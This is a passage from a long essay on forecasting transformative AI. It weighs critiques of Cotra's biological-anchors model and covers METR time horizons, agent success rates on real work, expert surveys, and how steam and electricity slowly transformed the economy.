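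Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch's numbers, but Crox changed both the growth rates and the amount of compute required for full automation. The new growth rates alone moved the date for AI able to automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the work in AI research. Davidson had estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating a little to automating everything. Starting from a more capable system brought full automation closer, so Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

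That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. Crox then assumed that growth would slow as data centres became too expensive, and got a mean of 2030, ranging from 2026 in his aggressive scenario to 2035 in his conservative one. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. So measured growth rates explain only about half of the move from 2040 to 2030, and the rest depends on a judgement about how useful AI already was in 2024.

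Epoch's figure for algorithms is also less certain than a count of chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes the threefold yearly fall in development cost to better data as well as better training techniques. Some techniques help only one family of models, and others help large models much more than small ones, so a single number doesn't capture progress as well as the formula requires.

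It is also too early to say how far off Cotra's date was, because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander argues that 2030 is about right because it matches what informed people now expect. This is reasonable evidence, but those people could be wrong too. The error in the growth rate is better established, because Epoch measured the growth after Cotra had forecast it.

### Does the brain say anything about the requirement?

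Yudkowsky argued in 2021, well before Epoch's figures were available, that the whole approach was hopeless. His critique is a set of imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters. In one, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people accept the comparison based on computation only because they know less about computation than about energy.

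This objection concerns the required level, and nothing since 2020 has refuted it. Alexander replies that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. But this only shows that her average is close to one of her own guesses, which nobody can check until somebody has trained a transformative model.

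In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on another problem with the required level, which David Schneider-Joseph had found. To judge how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain, Cotra compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have come out about the same in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve by more than nine orders of magnitude in twenty years, so an estimate that would have been about the same in 2000 is a poor starting point for measuring progress after 2020.

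In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method but still found it useful for setting limits on when transformative AI might arrive. If even the computing power needed to rerun evolution will become affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is hundreds of years away. He had made a related argument in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions about AI development that the report did not make.

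Cotra's forecast still looks sound as a limit on how late transformative AI could come, and faster growth makes that limit more likely to hold. The forecast was much less useful as a limit on how early it could come. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, and anyone who planned around her median would have thought there were decades left to prepare. Yudkowsky also questioned whether the forecast was a reliable upper limit, since it assumed that scaling up existing methods would work at all.

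He also made a less fair complaint. He noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, and cited a joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years in the future. Moravec is a counterexample, because from the mid-1980s until 2004 he kept predicting it for the 2020s or around 2030, while his predicted wait shrank from about forty years to about twenty-five.

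### Could anyone have known the growth rate?

Yudkowsky's better argument was that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot. Moravec plotted it carefully and, in Yudkowsky's view, ignored the other two.

Cotra had tried to account for knowledge through her estimate of algorithmic progress, so Yudkowsky tested that estimate against history. If algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, they became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have been able to match the AI of 2021 with fifty times as much computing power. He thought this was absurd, because researchers in 2006 could barely train a network more than a few layers deep, and adding computing power to such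 a network would have achieved very little.

This criticism now looks very good. Yudkowsky said that a fairly small advance within deep learning would overturn Cotra's calculation if it made costs fall by more than half every two years. Costs have since fallen by about two thirds every year. Alexander credits him with expecting an earlier date but notes, correctly, that the entirely new approach he anticipated has not appeared. Yudkowsky's argument didn't depend on one, though. His more specific guesses did worse. He suspected that the GPT design would stop improving much around the level he imagined for GPT-4, and he didn't expect much from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text and are now common.

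He also had no better way to estimate the growth rate. He advised saying "I don't know" and planning for two years' warning or less. In his dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that he can't both call the forecast uninformative and say its date is too late. He concedes that the objection is partly fair, but replies that the method gives very little information about the date and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

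Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, correctly objected that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, and he came closest to identifying the guess that failed. His main example was Moore's law. He argued that Cotra's long report mostly restated the assumption that it would continue, because if computing keeps getting cheaper, even the most wasteful method eventually becomes affordable. Moore's law turned out not to be the problem. The guess that failed was his secondary example, the forecast for algorithms. He said, almost in passing, that this forecast depended mainly on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

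Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the most practical criticism in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Cotra had used a wide range of values for the required computation but single values for how fast chips and algorithms would improve. He thought these should have been ranges too, and he expected faster algorithmic progress. His own most likely period was 2025 to 2040. With the gap fixed at 10¹², the formula gives a wait of 30 years if growth is 2.5-fold a year and 12 years if it is 10.7-fold, even without uncertainty about the brain. Had Cotra used such a range, her median might still have been late, but she would have given much more weight to the 2030s.

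The participants in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament about risks to humanity, seem to have distrusted the method for a different reason. They forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's model, and those forecasts implied earlier dates than the participants gave when asked directly. They must have either expected something besides computation to cause a delay or not noticed the inconsistency.

### Computing power after training

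Alexander finds this history encouraging for forecasting. He argues that progress did come from more computing power and better algorithms, and that fixing one or two numbers would have given a forecast that still looked good six years later. One reply to him disagrees, because part of the recent progress came from test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, which Cotra's model didn't include. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, so a model can do better on a hard problem by using more computation.

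As a result, GPT-5 did not follow the old pattern. By one estimate, OpenAI trained it with only about two and a half times as much computation as GPT-4, whereas each of the previous two generations had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Yet AI progress sped up in this period. The reply argues that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, and that it altered the relationship between computation and ability that Cotra relied on.

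Alexander also sees a bend around 2024 in the trend for the length of tasks that models can complete, but he thinks it was too small to matter much across twelve orders of magnitude. A good economic argument supports him. A company pays for training once and can then use the model as often as it likes, but it pays for test-time compute on every problem, and at some point hiring a person becomes cheaper. This limits how much test-time compute developers can use at any given price of computing, though the limit rises as computing gets cheaper.

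The method remained more useful after this change than Yudkowsky would have expected, because computing power still drives progress. But forecasters now have to count it in two places. Someone who tracked only the size of training runs would have expected GPT-5 to be a modest improvement on GPT-4.

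## What would count as maturity for AI capabilities?

Computing power is only an input. To say when AI will be mature for some use, a forecaster also needs to measure what AI systems can do and know what level the use requires. The main candidate measures are the range of a system's abilities, the length of the tasks it can finish, how often it succeeds, and whether its work is good enough for a paying client. In late 2026, AI looks much more mature on some of these measures than on others.

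### Breadth

A system that could do everything a person can do would be mature for almost any job, so one approach is to list human abilities and assess AI on each. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, have nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth is roughly human. The OECD's experts put the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Two years later the ratings for language and problem solving are surely too low, but the format is still useful because a high score for one ability can't hide a low score for another.

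Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas, often combine such a list into one number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and makes each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. A system that could not store such memories but was perfect at the other nine abilities would still score 90%. It might well be mature for translating letters, but nobody could put it in charge of a year-long project.

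Breadth is also the wrong test for some kinds of transformative AI. A system that could do all the work of AI research and couldn't pick up a cup would fail on several of the OECD's scales, but it might still be transformative.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, rather than listing abilities. It introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

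1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task, which is usually in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

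The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^*k*

When the task is as long as the horizon, the odds of success are 1 to 1. The number *k* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it can be small. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon in December 2025 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Since 80% means odds of 4 to 1, *k* was about 0.58. If the same curve held up to 99% success, the model's horizon at that level would have been about seven seconds.

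The seven-second figure is only a rough guide. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate, because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that nobody has the data at 95% or 99% reliability to show this.

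A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. The people METR times are new to the task, so two hours is roughly what a new hire or freelancer would need. Somebody who knew the project might take a fraction of that.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. According to METR (2026), horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, growing nearly fourfold each year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

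Measurement is harder partly because of this success. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 collection were eight hours or longer, and METR warns that the collection can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Timothy Lee pointed out in April that the interval around Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Adding longer tasks would narrow that interval, but they are expensive to time. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a 27-hour task costs about $4,000, and METR needs several attempts at each task.

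The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, whereas *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives the same model about 38 hours on a different set of machine-learning problems. The doubling time on those problems was 4.8 months, so the two sets of results differ much more in level than in trend.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reached a similar conclusion. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a handful of people and leaves out those who gave up. Allowing for such uncertainties changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical. At the current rate of growth, an error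 that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

Tasks that depend on judgement are the hardest to score. A program can check whether code runs, but it can't check in advance whether a research idea is worth a year's work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks like these, but METR can't express the improvement in hours as confidently as it can for tasks a program can check.

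Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how mature AI capabilities are. METR relied partly on inside information when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### When success half the time is enough

A system that fails half the time sounds useless, but whether it is depends on how much it costs to find the failures. Suppose a job takes a person four hours and costs $400. An AI attempt costs $10, and the person does the job from scratch whenever the AI has failed. Using the AI saves money if:

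cost of an attempt + cost of checking < chance of success × cost of a person doing the job

With a 50% chance of success, the right-hand side is $200. If the job is a piece of code and running the tests costs $5, the left-hand side is $15. The average cost of the job falls from $400 to $215, so the AI is mature enough to be worth using. But if the job is a market report and somebody must spend three hours tracing every figure to its source, the left-hand side is $310. Using the AI then raises the average cost to $510, so it isn't worth using, even though the system, the length of the job and the success rate are the same.

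Skipping the check doesn't help if mistakes are expensive. If an undetected error costs $20,000, and we assume for simplicity that the person never makes one, the AI must succeed more than 98% of the time to save money. Marcus is right that a 50% horizon doesn't show whether a system is that reliable.

When results are easy to check, the AI can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. In practice the rate is lower, because a system tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not have raised its success rate on these tasks much above two thirds. An employer who could tell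 in advance which third a job belonged to would get far more from GPT-5 than its average suggests.

### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom do lasting harm. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which show AI improving on messier tasks.

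OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. So the agents' 50% horizon in October was around two hours, far below METR's figure of 27 hours.

Much of this gap may come from whose completion times are used. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR uses. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours could take an OpenAI researcher under three, which is roughly the task length at which the company's agents succeed about half the time. The match could be a coincidence, but the two results don't obviously conflict.

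The gap between benchmarks and real work is harder to explain away at 80% success. Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolations from benchmark scores had given horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that the gap is growing.

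OpenAI's published rates roughly support him. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the two figures for each month, and treating every task in a band as if it were of the band's middle length, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and the result would change if the short tasks behaved differently from the long ones. But if it is even approximately right, OpenAI's agents became able to finish much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Someone who needs dependable work would have seen little progress in a period when METR's chart rose steeply.

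### Would a client pay for it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closest to testing maturity in the ordinary sense. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including animations, architectural drawings, video games and product designs. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about eleven hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

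In October 2025 the best agent's work passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failed submissions were corrupted files, videos a few seconds long or childish drawings. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for two slightly earlier models, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 2.5% an agent has little practical use, but at 41.3% it is worth trying on any project where the client can quickly tell whether the result is good. Clients can usually do that with an animation, but a mistake in an architectural drawing could go unnoticed until construction starts.

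The index leaves out much of what freelancers do, such as clarifying what the client wants, adapting when the client changes their mind and defending an invoice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

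A pass rate also leaves out the cost of the work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure METR has proposed that includes it. This "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement for the same money, so the AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, and their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Apparent gains by two older models turned out to be noise. By this measure, the better models of mid-2026 were mature for small improvements to an already well-tuned program, but people were still cheaper for larger ones.

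### Halfway to what?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say how far along AI is overall, because no scale of AI capability has equal intervals. Like readiness levels, such scales can rank systems but can't show how far apart they are. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it wouldn't make sense to call them 50% better.

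The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has the same problem. Epoch assumes that success on every benchmark follows one standard S-shaped curve, so a rise from 27% to 50% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Lewis points out that these gains count as equal because of this assumption, and that other curves fit the data about as well.

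Time horizons look more promising because hours are a fixed unit, but capability may not grow in proportion to the horizon. If it did, Lewis notes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The midpoint between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 would be roughly o3, a model from 2025. He suspects that horizons grow exponentially partly because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. A mathematics student may take weeks over a problem that a professor solves in an hour, but few would say the professor is a hundred times better at maths.

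This undermines any claim that AI is "halfway there". Suppose the target is a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. At 27 hours, AI is 16% of the way there measured in hours, and 80% measured in doublings from a one-minute horizon. Both figures are correct, and choosing between them requires the scale that Lewis says nobody has.

Lewis also questions whether progress really sped up in 2024, as both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons suggest. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, while its longer ones need many actions in a row. If a task has 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 36%. So steady improvement would look like acceleration when models moved from short tasks to long ones. Many of the benchmarks introduced at about the same time also tested the kind of reasoning that new models were good at. Lewis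 concedes that his evidence on this is far from conclusive.

Lewis considers the reply that employers pay by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long may be twice as useful. The evidence for this is weak. While time horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed the engineers by about 20% to finding that it sped them up by about 20%, with many caveats. Another reply is that early thermometers also disagreed with one another, and physicists eventually worked out what temperature was. Lewis thinks researchers could do the same for AI capabilities, but doesn't expect it soon.

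A better reply is that a forecast of maturity needs only a measure that rises as systems improve, a reasonably steady trend, and the level that the use requires. The intervals on the measure don't have to be equal. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI goes from a 27-hour horizon to a one-month horizon in about nine and a half months, whether the chart's axis shows hours or doublings. Lewis's argument therefore rules out claims about what fraction of the way to maturity AI has come, but not claims about dates. Forecasters still have to find the required level, which remains the AI Futures Project's problem with its automated coder.

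### What experts expected

The economist Robin Hanson built a forecasting method on the kind of question Lewis objects to. He reasoned that researchers know their own subfield's past much better than they know the future of AI as a whole. Over several years he asked about a dozen AI researchers how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. In a 2012 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reported that the typical answer was 5 to 10%, and that most had noticed no acceleration. At that pace, covering the full distance would take two to four centuries.

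It is hard to turn the share of progress made so far into a date. If progress adds the same amount every year, a field that covered 5% in twenty years needs another 380 years. But a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months goes from 5% of a target to all of it in under 16 months. Even if the researchers described the past accurately, their method could have given a date that was wrong by centuries.

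Later surveys asked for dates directly. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ran the largest ones. They asked some researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. They told both groups to consider only what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

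| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the median date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks. Some respondents may have pictured a surgeon or a judge and considered responsibility and trust as well as skill. The occupations question also came after others about particular jobs, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. The change of wording moved the median date by far more than seven years of progress did, so neither date is a reliable estimate of when AI will mature.

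The surveys were more useful for identifying milestones to watch than for predicting when AI would reach them. In 2016, the median forecast was that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student got 90. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but chatbots were doing so by 2023. In the 2022 XPT forecasting tournament, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

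The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as quickly and neatly as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. The milestones that came early mostly involved text. Mathematics problems have right answers, so developers can train models on them by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. This is much harder to do where success is vague or slow to appear. Knowing in 2016 which tasks a program could check would have been a better guide to the order of events than the survey's dates.

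A newer panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has surveyed several hundred experts repeatedly since 2025. In the first results, they gave about a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They thought a slow scenario was slightly more likely. So experts disagree about the speed of progress at least as much as before, and now about the next few years as well as the next century.

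### A threshold for each use

None of the four measures has a level at which AI becomes mature in general, because success varies widely between tasks, even within one company's work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

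Even these rates aren't enough to rank the uses by maturity. Monitoring has the highest rate, but 79% may be too low to leave an agent alone overnight, because missing a fault in a training run could waste millions of dollars. Code has the lowest, but an attempt that works one time in four can still be worthwhile if good tests exist. If the tests are poor, it may do more harm than good, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a researcher a long time to find and fix.

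To judge whether AI is mature for a given use, a forecaster therefore needs to know what success rate the use requires, how much it costs to check the AI's work and how much the AI itself costs. These are known well enough to say that AI is already mature for many kinds of coding, but not for taking over AI research, the use that matters most to many forecasts. Much of AI research is deciding which experiments are worth running, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them. Models could quickly get better at this, but a rising time horizon on checkable tasks wouldn't necessarily show that they had.

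## Why did steam and electricity take decades to change the economy, and does AI face the same delay?

AI is already worth its cost for many kinds of coding, so nobody needs to forecast when it will mature for those uses. It is harder to estimate how long an economy takes to change once a technology works. The usual estimates are about eighty years for steam and forty for electricity. If AI takes as long as electricity did, it could do most office work by 2028 and still not transform the economy until the 2060s.

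Steam and electricity are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Early versions are crude and suit only a few uses. As the core technology gets better and cheaper, more people find it worth using, but to get much out of it they usually have to invent something to go with it, which economists call a complement. A weaver, for example, needs a power loom to make use of a steam engine. Better engines encourage people to design looms for them, and as more looms are sold, improving the engine becomes more worthwhile. The measured gains come last because firms have to pay for the complements before they benefit from them.

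Economists all count steam and electricity as general-purpose technologies. But David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, complain that economists have given so many technologies this label that history may not have been long enough for that many revolutions.

### Eighty years after Watt

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Crafts (2003) estimated how much steam added to annual growth in British output per worker. He added the effect of having more engines to the effect of each engine's power getting cheaper.

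Crafts estimated that steam added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth from 1870 to 1910. Extra engines contributed about 0.09 points, because steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and engines earned about 2.2% of national income (3.9 × 0.022). Cheaper steam power contributed the other 0.05 points. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in 1900 prices, which saved about £37.7 million across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, or 1.84% of GDP spread over four decades. Crafts did the same calculation for earlier periods and for railways.

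| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam did almost nothing for productivity during what people usually call the industrial revolution. In 1830 steam engines supplied no more power in Britain than water wheels did and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

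Steam took decades to change the economy mainly because the early engines weren't good enough. Watt's design ran at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal an hour per horsepower. Early in the 19th century, Arthur Woolf built more economical high-pressure engines for Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive. But high pressure needed much better boilers, and it wasn't profitable in textile mills until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. A horsepower in a Manchester mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870.

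Steam's famous eighty-year lag is counted from a machine that was not yet mature for most of the uses that mattered. Steam's strongest period began within about ten years of the Lancashire boiler. Steam is therefore a fairly good case for maturity-based forecasting. Someone who had plotted the cost of a horsepower would have seen no improvement for thirty years and then a steep fall, and would have expected the gains at roughly the right time. Railways support this less clearly, because they account for most of steam's contribution at its peak and the track had to be laid first. But Britain built them quickly. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and about 7,000 miles of track were open by the early 1850s.

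Crafts leaves out spillovers, the gains steam made possible elsewhere that nobody paid the engine makers for. He thinks they were negligible before 1850 but may have been important afterwards, when steadier engines helped manufacturers run larger factories. Including them would make steam's effect look bigger and probably even later.

His figures also show that a large historical change can add little to annual growth. In Britain from 1780 to 1831, productivity growth not explained by extra capital or labour averaged only 0.3% a year. Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the industrial revolution, so an economist waiting for a surge in the productivity statistics could miss the start of a similar transition.

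### A motor for each machine

Electricity is a harder case for the forecaster, because good motors existed decades before the gains arrived.

In a 19th-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned from morning to night, no matter how many machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire building (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the work called for a different layout.

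Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable direct-current motors of more than one horsepower in 1885. Factory owners mostly used these motors to turn the shafts they already had. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. The owners got cheaper power from a dam upriver, but the mill worked as it had before.

From the 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short shaft. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting, and staff could leave sections switched off when they weren't needed. The last step was to replace the shafts with a motor on each machine. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

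Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the share of factory drive that came from each source.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 78% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% |

Paul David made this history famous by comparing it with the slow payoff from computers. David (1990) wrote that people in 1900 might well have remarked that dynamos were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, though only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. The big gains came after the First World War. According to David and Wright, American manufacturers had been raising output relative to labour and capital by less than 1% a year for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 they raised it by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main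 branches of industry.

Electricity from the grid became much cheaper in real terms only after about 1914, so price explains part of the delay. But David and Wright attribute most of it to old factories that still worked. An owner deciding whether to electrify had to compare the full cost of a new building and new machines with only the running cost of the old ones, which he had already paid for. A new factory could be clearly better but not worth building until the old one wore out or demand outgrew it. In the 1920s investment was booming, and many firms were building new factories anyway.

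Electricity was only one cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it. Industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to other prices, which gave employers good reason to use their workers more efficiently. If the war and the new laws had come ten years later, the surge might have come later too, and nobody could have predicted that delay from the price or quality of electric motors.

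### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may also exaggerate the delay. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that firms adopting a general-purpose technology invest heavily in things like new processes and training. National accounts record the work that goes into this investment but mostly miss what it produces.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees normally make goods worth 100 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around a new technology. In the third year they go back to making goods, and the new methods raise output to 105.

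| Year | Goods | Redesign | Goods plus redesign | Change in official productivity | Change with redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 105 | 0 | 105 | +17% | +5% |

Official productivity falls by a tenth and later jumps by a sixth, although the employees' actual productivity stayed the same for the first three years and was 5% higher in the last. The curve is named for the shape of this dip and steep rise. An economist who treated the redesign as an asset worth 20 would credit the extra 5 to that asset, as a return of 25%, which would leave no unexplained productivity growth.

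When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to the United States, they found that counting the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software put the country's productivity level 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. That gap built up over a long time. If it took thirty years, the hidden investment added about half a percentage point to growth each year.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI over flat productivity figures, but it gives little reason to expect a boom. In the first two years, a redesign that will never raise productivity looks the same in the official figures as one that eventually will. Telling them apart requires looking inside firms to see whether people are reorganising their work or just adding a chatbot to it, much as the Taftville mill added a motor to its pulleys.

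### Why AI might take as long

The best-known case for a slow transition is the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so its effects could take decades even if its abilities keep improving fast. In his slides, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and speed limits.

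| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | Studies of how much they help users | Unreliability, and the last few awkward cases |
| Early adoption | Surveys | Learning to use the product, and safety |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

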